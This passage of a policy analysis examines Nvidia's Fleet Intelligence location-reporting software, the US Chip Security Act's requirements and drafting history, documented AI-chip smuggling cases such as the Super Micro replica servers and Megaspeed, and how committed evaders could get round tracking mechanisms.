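Nvidia markets Fleet Intelligence, a reporting mechanism, mainly as a way to keep expensive machines busy and spot failing parts. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on every computer that holds GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer downloads the agent as a Linux package, creates a code that ties the machine to the company's account, and runs a command to connect the agent to Nvidia's service. The machine appears on the customer's dashboard one to five minutes later.

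From then on the agent sends Nvidia each chip's usage, temperature and power draw, along with any errors and the driver and operating system versions. When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, it said the agent can read this information but can't change the machine's settings. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also checks the chip's signed firmware measurements through Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Customers can download an inventory of their machines, which is presumably what an export official would ask to see in an audit.

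The evidence about location is harder to assess. Customers sort their machines by hand into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, so a zone labelled Malaysia shows only where the customer says the machines are. Any independent evidence comes from timing the delay in communication between the machines and Nvidia's servers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (Reuters, December 2025) cites an Nvidia official who said this would be about as accurate as other internet services' location estimates. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the same method. Neither account makes clear whether Nvidia's server or the customer's machine measures the delay. CafeF's description suggests that the customer's machine does, which would make the evidence much weaker.

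The software monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it doesn't support attestation on Hopper, the oldest of the three. The H100 is a Hopper chip and can sign reports about itself, so the limit seems to be in Nvidia's service, not in the hardware. While that limit remains, the entry for an H100 depends on software running on a machine that the owner controls.

### From an option to a condition

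When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called it "opt-in", and KrASIA's *Nvidia builds tool to trace chip use* (2025) reported that it had no remote access and no kill switch for disabling a chip from afar. The software is still free and still can't disable a chip, but on 30 November foreign neoclouds lost the choice of whether to install it, at least on paper. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) interprets this as making the tool a condition of buying.

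Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. No outsider has checked the figure, and Nvidia gave no total for the chips it has sold, so nobody can work out what share of them the service covers. But the number is not large, since Nvidia says it runs "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in its DGX Cloud alone.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers, or whether the Bureau of Industry and Security will receive the data outside audits. It has not announced any penalty either, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also notes. The obvious sanction would be to stop selling to a provider that refused, but this would hurt only providers that want more chips.

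Whether the requirement applies also depends on the kind of customer. It does not cover a foreign university or car maker that buys the same GPUs for its own use, or an American cloud company's data centre in Johor. Nvidia will also continue to visit sites after delivery to check that the products are still where they should be, and this measure is more relevant to these customers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

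The Chip Security Act would cover far more owners. Its most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered in June for the House's annual defence bill. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip exported to a foreign country, re-exported, or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds.

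The requirement covers products under the export codes for advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and close equivalents, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. Central processors, most network switches and all chips in the United States are exempt. The mechanism rules apply to chip designers, not to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC. Because an export or transfer triggers the requirement, a chip already in Malaysia would probably not be covered as long as it stayed with the same user for the same purpose.

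Despite its name, a chip security mechanism doesn't have to involve the chip. Huizenga's text accepts:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic "attestations" that every chip is accounted for, made by a company with its headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another body the Secretary considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
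- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

An attestation in this list is a statement by a company rather than a signature produced by a chip. To rely on it, an American company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud provider could therefore comply in Johor without sending any pings. The Commerce Department may set different requirements for different regions and parties, so it could accept an attestation from a large American company and require pings from a little-known reseller nearby.

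Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the "periodic" audits in the first option need not be random or made at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can rearrange the machines beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, since smugglers have already fooled inspectors with replica servers. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring unannounced visits.

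Nvidia's software might satisfy the third option, depending on whether Commerce accepts servers run by the chip's own seller as trusted landmarks and on who measures the delay.

### Deadlines, reports and kill switches

If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms within 210 days, by late July 2027, and propose regulations by late September. The final rule, which would impose the first requirement, would be due by the end of 2027. In a second stage, Commerce would assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could make them compulsory within another two years, so perhaps not until the end of 2030.

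The original bill, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, was shorter and stricter.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the mechanism | Verify the chip's location | Show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports to Commerce | Compulsory when a licence holder has credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require them when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
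| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | No such study, and a clause on kill switches and geofencing |
| Waiver | None | Available on competitiveness and security grounds, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Most of the softening had happened by July 2025, when a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) already had the one-year deadline, the list of accepted methods and the clause on kill switches. Rehman assumes that the chip industry, mainly its American trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, pushed for the longer deadlines. In March 2026 the mechanisms had to work "to the maximum extent practicable", but by June they only had to be consistent with what Commerce itself recommended to Congress.

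The new purpose fits what timing can prove, since pings can rule out a distant country but can't confirm an address. However, it excludes some unauthorised moves. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter who found out that an owner had moved chips from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would have had to report it. The 2026 mechanism would be meant to detect only diversion to a destination of concern.

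The change to reporting could make the Act weaker or stronger, depending on what Commerce does. Commerce no longer has to require reports, but if it does, an exporter would have to report a chip that merely failed to confirm its location, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter that received no location data from a chip might have had no credible information, and so nothing to report.

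Both versions allow Commerce to keep a chip registry, with each chip's location and current user, but don't require it. Huizenga's text extends the duty to supply information for the registry from licence holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips.

Under the clause on kill switches, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means restricting where a chip will work, like the region locking that IAPS described. The Act also doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It therefore doesn't mandate operating licences, cluster authorisation or any other enforcement mechanism that limits the chip, but it doesn't ban them either. The same list of clauses preserves Commerce's existing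 powers, and a later law, such as the one Foster plans, could require what this one leaves out.

### How close the Act is to becoming law

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

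Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that his was the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Her sources said that the bills had changed little and that Congress might release the package within days. When she reported this, neither chamber had passed the final package, so the Act was not yet law and its wording could still differ from Huizenga's text.

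In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The Chip Security Act, however, has now survived the stage at which an administration usually asks for its last changes, so it is likely to pass.

### Is tracking feasible?

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to argue that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. According to Newsroom America, Foster, the congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia privately acknowledged to him that tracking was feasible. Foster wants the bill to pass, and outsiders can't check a private conversation. Still, Nvidia's later actions fit his account better than the industry's. By December 2025 it had privately demonstrated its own tracking software, and a year later, in a statement after a Senate hearing, it promoted the software as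 a "new piece of technology".

The objection is stronger if it concerns accuracy. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is still enough to tell Johor from China. Nobody outside Nvidia has published a test of Fleet Intelligence on thousands of chips in the countries that matter most, so its reliability there is unknown.

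The Act also gives the industry some leeway, because Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment and can accept audits where pings don't work. A company can reasonably doubt that ping timing will work behind every firewall, but it would have trouble claiming that auditors can't count its servers.

### New security holes and privacy

Any function that lets an outsider communicate with a chip could give an attacker a way in. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in August 2025, warning that kill switches and back doors would be a gift to hackers. Fleet Intelligence avoids the most dangerous version of this problem because its agent only reads and sends information. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so customers can inspect what it collects or save a sample of its output to their own disk before sending anything.

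These are good precautions, but they don't remove the risk. The agent adds another program, with an outside connection, to machines that may hold valuable models. A thief could also use a list of where thousands of GPUs are and which software versions they run to look for unpatched machines. A simpler location check, with a signed reply and a landmark server, would create less risk because it would need less data.

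Lawmakers have slightly weakened their assurance about chip security. The July 2025 draft said that the Act did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Huizenga's version says "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for small risks and for disputes over which risks count as small. Commerce would also have to study whether stronger mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities, but only in the second stage.

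For a neocloud, privacy is largely a commercial matter. Readings of power and use show how much of its capacity it has rented out, and they go to Nvidia, which sets the price of its next order. Nvidia replies that the agent collects only data about the machines, and customers can choose how long the service keeps that data, with a default of 365 days. Neither point addresses a customer's objection to its supplier knowing how business is going. A location check doesn't need power or use readings, so Nvidia could meet this objection by offering a version that reports only identity, firmware and timing.

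A different concern is that Commerce could hold a record of who uses each exported chip. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to prioritise reducing confidentiality risks when it develops the stronger mechanisms, and to be flexible where foreign privacy laws or rules on keeping data in the country interfere. It does not limit how long Commerce may keep the record or who else in government may see it.

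### Suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials suspect that American chips could be used to spy on their owners or be shut off on command. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the new location software was also drawing scrutiny in Beijing.

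The evidence supports Nvidia on the narrow point. The agent is separate software that the owner installs, its code is public, and it cannot stop a chip. But a sceptical regulator would worry about the firmware underneath, which is mostly closed. Only Nvidia can sign it, and a future release could add functions. An owner can decline an update, but not indefinitely if new software comes to require it. Publishing the agent's code does not remove these risks, and the clause on kill switches gives limited reassurance because another American law could reverse it.

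Beijing's distrust costs Nvidia less than it once would have. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to ship to China, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still took in $2.4 billion from sales of weaker chips to the region in the three months to October. The greater commercial risk may be that buyers in third countries come to share China's suspicion.

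### Lost sales

Some sellers fear that extra checks will drive honest customers away. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, is one of the few that have commented in detail. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about vilifying a whole region and said the effect on sales was still "to be determined".

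Rudometkin objected mainly to the government's new licensing rules, not the software. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), November's remote-access rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions. Rudometkin said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence, which is free, if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

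The Act was written with this exchange in mind. The 2025 bill suggested that better checks could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries, and Huizenga's text would require Commerce to recommend any rules it could relax for chips with the mechanisms. But exporters would bear the cost first, and neither version promises them anything in return.

Foreign competition is the hardest part of the objection to answer. If a buyer who dislikes American tracking chose a chip from another country because of the Act, an American firm would lose the sale and the buyer would be no easier to monitor. Commerce would have to assess foreign competitors every year. It could waive the requirements only if three conditions all held: the requirements placed an undue burden on American firms, they were inconsistent with national security, and Commerce's other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient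 volume of foreign chips outside the rules. This makes the waiver difficult to use. No one has yet published figures for sales lost to location checks alone, and these losses would be hard to separate from the much larger effect of the export bans.

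## What would they have shown in known smuggling cases?

No government has yet run a mandatory scheme of chip checks against smugglers. The closest substitute for evidence from such a scheme is a handful of cases in which court papers or official statements describe how chips left the permitted supply chain. Any account of what a mechanism would have registered in these cases is an inference, and it assumes that the mechanism was already working on the chips involved.

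### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip such as the B200 counts for more than one. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

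Specific allegations cover part of this total. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and investigative journalism and counted about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of those H100-equivalents, or almost 90 per cent. So far, the Super Micro case has led to one guilty plea, and nobody has been charged in the Megaspeed case.

The rest is inference. Epoch AI reduces the documented figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

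total smuggled = chips that reached China in known cases / share of smuggling that comes to light

If 130,000 H100-equivalents reached China in the known cases, and those cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 520,000. If they are only a tenth, the total is 1.3 million, and if they are four-fifths, it is about 160,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI's central guess of a quarter is influenced by the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

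A second calculation starts from the black market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of about 700,000 through 2025, compared with 530,000 for the first. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both methods rely on some of the same cases. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk are also broadly consistent, but Epoch AI took its seller figures from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's total. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "probably hundreds of thousands".

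Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had repeatedly said he had seen no evidence of diversion to China. A year later, on 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* adds that he blamed a very complicated supply chain. His admission settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't narrow Epoch AI's range.

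### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company that uses Nvidia's chips in its machines. One of the men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the buyer on paper was an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a shipping company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

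Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no firm figure for the rest. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* explains that the diversions were rushed because a rule due to take effect in mid-May would have required licences for AI chips going to Southeast Asia.

Most of the case is still unproven. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

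The people allegedly deceived were Super Micro's own compliance staff and, later, the Department of Commerce. As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment says Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. It also says Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

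The defendants also allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that Sun photographed and filmed the replicas for one auditor, who was elsewhere at entertainment paid for by Company-1. Before a Commerce inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes. The Department of Justice's announcement doesn't say what first alerted investigators.

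A chip registry would have listed billions of dollars' worth of servers under a company that lacked the space to run them. An official who noticed this might have asked questions, but the false leases were meant for such questions. An auditor who compared the registry's serial numbers only with stickers would still have missed the replicas.

A location check would have shown that the smuggled chips had not replied. Suppose each chip had to reply to a landmark server within 90 days of delivery. Company-1 began buying in 2024, and if most of its early servers also went to China, replies from a large batch would have been overdue before the rush of spring 2025. A rule against selling more chips to a customer with many overdue replies could have stopped the $510 million worth of servers from leaving. Without that rule, officials would have learned in about August 2025 that those servers were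 missing, roughly three months after they had gone.

Someone outside the sales side of the company would have needed to receive the results. If a co-founder could get shipments released over the objections of his compliance staff, he could probably also have explained away some chips that did not respond.

Only an operating licence could have affected the servers after they reached China. Company-1 looked like the lawful owner, so it could have applied for licences and forwarded the files to the real users. But officials could have refused to renew the licences once they lost confidence in Company-1. With Petrie's sample licence, which lasts just under a week, chips with no licences in reserve would soon have stopped unless someone had defeated the meter.

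### What the replicas mean for inspections

An inspector who only counts boxes and reads their stickers can't confirm that the chips are there. In another case in Epoch AI's database, a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled.

Demanding a fresh signed reply would expose a replica, and the inspector doesn't need to test every machine. If a share f of the machines are replicas and the inspector picks n of them at random from a large warehouse, the chance of missing every replica is about:

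(1 − f)ⁿ

If half the machines are replicas, testing seven gives a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 per cent are replicas, seven tests would miss them all about 70 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need 59 tests to bring the chance of missing them below 5 per cent. Given the thousands of replicas alleged in the Super Micro case, a handful of tests would very probably have found one.

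The machines have to be switched on to be checked, which is difficult in a warehouse. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so the eight in a typical server can draw 5.6 kilowatts. An inspector could have a few servers started on a test bench, but the inspector, not the owner, would have to choose them at random.

The reply must also come from the machine in the room. A replica with a hidden connection could pass the question to a real server in China and return a genuine signature. Distance bounding would expose this, because relaying the question to China and back would delay the reply. If Commerce issued the random numbers and checked the signatures itself, an auditor who never visited could not simply report a pass.

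Huizenga's text accepts audits in place of pings, and those audits don't require anyone to switch a machine on. An exporter could therefore comply with the Chip Security Act through the same kind of inspection that the replicas were built to fool. Commerce could prevent this by requiring signed replies from a random sample of chips.

### The $160 million ring

Other smugglers bought their chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in funding for the scheme came from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong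 and Benlin Yuan, with conspiring to get chips out of the country. Those charges were still allegations when the department announced them in December 2025.

This time the deception targeted American sellers and customs. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes false certificates saying the chips would stay in the United States, and business addresses that were vacant office suites. In its complaint against Gong, the U.S. Department of Justice says he hired workers to cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for Sandkyan, apparently an invented brand. The export papers listed the goods as "adapters".

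Agents uncovered the ring through ordinary detective work. They stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce agent's sworn statement against Yuan, describes what followed. In May, a logistics company's representative told agents about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, and an undercover agent went there and watched two workers change the labels. The government detained the goods. The recipients, who thought the agent had stolen the goods, agreed to pay $1 million for their return. They first sent six people to open every box and count the contents, a more careful inspection than the one prosecutors describe at Company-1's warehouse. Their list included 91 H200 boards with eight chips each, or 728 chips.

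The schemes now being introduced would probably have missed these chips, because neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's new requirement covers chips in the United States. An exporter who declares a chip as an adapter would not register it or set it up to answer pings.

A registry that included domestic sales would have shown investigators orders worth millions of dollars going to offices that could not have powered the machines. A seller could also have waited for the chips in the first batch to reply from their declared address before shipping the next. Hong Kong is more than 13,000 km from Houston, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 130 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Houston by fibre, a delay long enough for even a crude timing check to detect.

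Customs officers would have gained less. A signed reply identifies an H200 whatever the label says, but the chips cross the border switched off, so an officer would have to suspect a box labelled as adapters, open it and test the contents. A 90-day allowance for installation would be a problem here too, because chips can leave the country before it ends. Hsu inspected one batch in North Carolina on 12 November 2024, and 13 days later it left for Singapore, on its way to Hong Kong.

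If operating licences had been compulsory, the buyers in China would have needed somebody in the United States to keep renewing them. Each application would have put another false statement on record and given officials another chance to ask where the chips were. But licences or pings would cover these chips only if they also applied to American owners, most of whom have nothing to do with exports. That would be a much larger intrusion than anything now before Congress.

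### Small orders from universities

C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, enough to buy roughly nine chips, or about one server, at the average price in the government records.

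C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) names several of the buyers. A state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many other products, where outsiders would have trouble spotting them.

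The contracts name the buyers and some of the sellers, but not who first took the chips out of the permitted supply chain or whom they deceived. The buyers may have had no reason to hide their purchases within China, since Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal there. An A100 bought in 2025 could have entered the country legally before the United States restricted it in October 2022.

The mechanisms would work poorly here. The A100 predates Nvidia's attestation feature, and gaming cards fall outside the Chip Security Act. With newer chips, the loss would be too small to notice. An honest owner of 1,000 chips might have 30 silent ones at any time, as in the earlier example, so four more would not stand out. A registry would help only if an investigator obtained a serial number, for example from a repair request, and could trace it to the first buyer. An operating licence would cause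 more trouble for the university, which would depend on a small reseller for new licence files every few weeks.

Missing 56 chips matters little compared with the roughly 80,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro case, but C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, and small sales can add up. In a 2024 investigation cited by Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, many of them handling dozens of chips a month. If 70 sellers each moved 36 chips a month, they would supply about 30,000 a year, and a location check might never show an unusual gap at any one customer.

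### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company and a very large buyer of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI, quoting press reports, says Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found machines equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other roughly 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

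The Departments of Commerce and Justice gave the official account in a joint statement in November 2026, which dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* relays at length. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In June 2025 its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Department of Justice then took over. The statement announces no charges, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes.

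Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. Huang told the Senate a year later that Nvidia still had no proof but was investigating. If anyone was deceived, it was probably Nvidia and the Department of Commerce.

Nvidia's suspicions about Megaspeed began with boxes that were supposed to hold servers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports Huang's explanation that servers often stay in their packaging for weeks or months before installation. He said that during one visit, Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff look inside some of the boxes. Staff cannot tell from the outside whether a box holds a server, and a ping cannot show this either, because a server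 still in its packaging does not respond.

A location check would have been useful here whichever side is right. If the 50,000 chips had been running in Malaysia or Indonesia, quick replies to a nearby landmark server would have shown that they were not in China, and Megaspeed could have cleared itself of the most serious suspicion without letting inspectors in. If the chips had not replied for months, investigators would have had a list of serial numbers to ask about. For chips still in boxes, an inspector could have chosen a sample to be switched on. Refusing that would have been harder to justify than refusing a general search.

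Even if every chip had replied to its ping, part of the case would remain open, because Megaspeed's largest customer is reportedly the Chinese company Alibaba, and pings don't identify who is renting the chips. An operating licence wouldn't have settled that question either, as long as Megaspeed qualified for renewal. If officials had become suspicious enough to refuse renewal, the missing chips would have stopped working wherever they were, but officials would also have had to decide what to do about the 86,000 chips that Nvidia had found.

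A registry would have needed to record each customer's company group as well as its name. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Megaspeed went on the "no sell" list. A registry that recorded ultimate owners could have flagged the first new order, but not one that treated Speedmatrix as an unrelated customer. Nvidia, however, says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, officials may already have known what the registry would have shown.

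## Do they do anything against an actor who never intends to comply?

The case against the mechanisms is short enough to set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mechanism works only on chips that carry it, and only while the holder leaves it working.
2. A committed evader will use other chips, keep his chips silent or tamper with them.
3. Therefore the mechanisms restrain only those who are willing to be restrained, and do nothing about smugglers or hostile states.

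Both premises describe what an evader can do with a chip he already has, and both are largely true. But the conclusion follows only if he can also get chips, keep them running and replace them without help from anyone who complies. In the Super Micro and Houston cases, prosecutors instead describe smugglers who went to great trouble to deceive compliance staff, auditors and American sellers, because those people controlled the supply.

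### Who makes the argument

Hoefer (2025) makes the fullest case that location tracking would do little against such an actor, in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, argues that the Chip Security Act would burden responsible American companies while barely disrupting smuggling networks, which already hide the real users behind third countries and complicated financing. He calls this "regulatory theater" and would rather the government vet customers, supervise resellers, monitor cloud providers and work with allies.

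Some of his technical claims have held up poorly. He wrote that tracking was not feasible at scale, but Nvidia now says its software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. He also thought that proxy networks could easily defeat pings, but a detour only adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look close. His central complaint doesn't depend on either claim, because a smuggler can unplug the network cable instead of using a proxy.

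The chip industry makes part of the same argument. In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies said that tracking requirements might cost too much and still not achieve their goals, according to Transformer. The trade bodies' members would bear much of the cost, which is a reason to read the letter with some care.

Supporters of these mechanisms disagree about how much evasion is acceptable. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that on-chip mechanisms are useful only if they work reliably while adversaries are actively trying to get round them. IAPS sets a lower standard, under which a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. The lower standard seems right for a reporting mechanism that a government adds to its existing controls. CNAS's standard is better when a government relaxes a control and relies on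 the mechanism instead.

Other sceptics think hardware is the wrong thing to control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the weakness of export controls partly to smuggling, but also to a hardware-centred approach that AI technology has outgrown. Ansari reports a more radical view from a scholar named Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. Governing it would then require controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

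### The ways out

An evader can buy from a maker that never built the mechanism into its chips, and China is the obvious source. Transformer mentioned reported efforts to triple Chinese production of AI chips in 2026, but actual output may differ. China's stock of chips that it made itself or bought legally from abroad is very roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is ChinaTalk's April total of 2.8 million, minus the rented share and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

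Gaming cards are another source of computing power. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips and may be better value. They would still exempt gaming cards from controls, because a buyer who collected enough for a large cluster would become conspicuous. The mechanisms would therefore not affect a small group that used a few cards to run or adapt a model.

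Using chips already sold is an easier way to evade these mechanisms, at least for a few years. All the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate reached China before any law required a location check. Some mechanisms can be added later, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that this may require temporary physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has no reason to grant. Aarne and Petrie propose using makers' records to conduct a census of older chips, then recalling some of them for refitting. They expect good coverage because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. The chips missed would include those held by actors who never intend to comply.

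Chips sold before the rule matter less as the world's total AI computing power grows. If that total doubled every year and every new chip carried a mechanism, the older chips would provide a sixteenth of it after four years, though they could still train everything they can train today.

An owner needs no technical skill to stop a chip from reporting, because they can block its messages, disconnect the machine or never connect it. Tampering is harder, though how hard depends on the chip's design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that makers appear to design most high-performance chips without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. Fixing a serious flaw found after the sale might mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

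Finally, an evader may need less computing power than the rules assume. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it, according to research that Ansari cites. A developer can also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one with much of the same ability. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, though DeepSeek-R1 has 67 times as many.

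Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements also help whoever has the most chips, so the best-equipped developers should stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. This is a good answer if export controls are meant to keep a lead over China, but it is less reassuring if the worry is a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon. A model that can provide that help is just as dangerous when a rival has a better one, and although defences might keep up, Aarne and Petrie can't guarantee it.

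### Three evaders

A small reseller can use only some of these ways to evade the controls. It can stop responding as easily as a government can, but it can't set up a chip factory or a laboratory for taking chips apart.

| Evader | What a reporting mechanism changes | What an enforcing mechanism changes |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from a law-abiding seller | The seller can stop further supply when chips go silent | Diverted chips stop when their permission runs out, unless someone defeats the lock |
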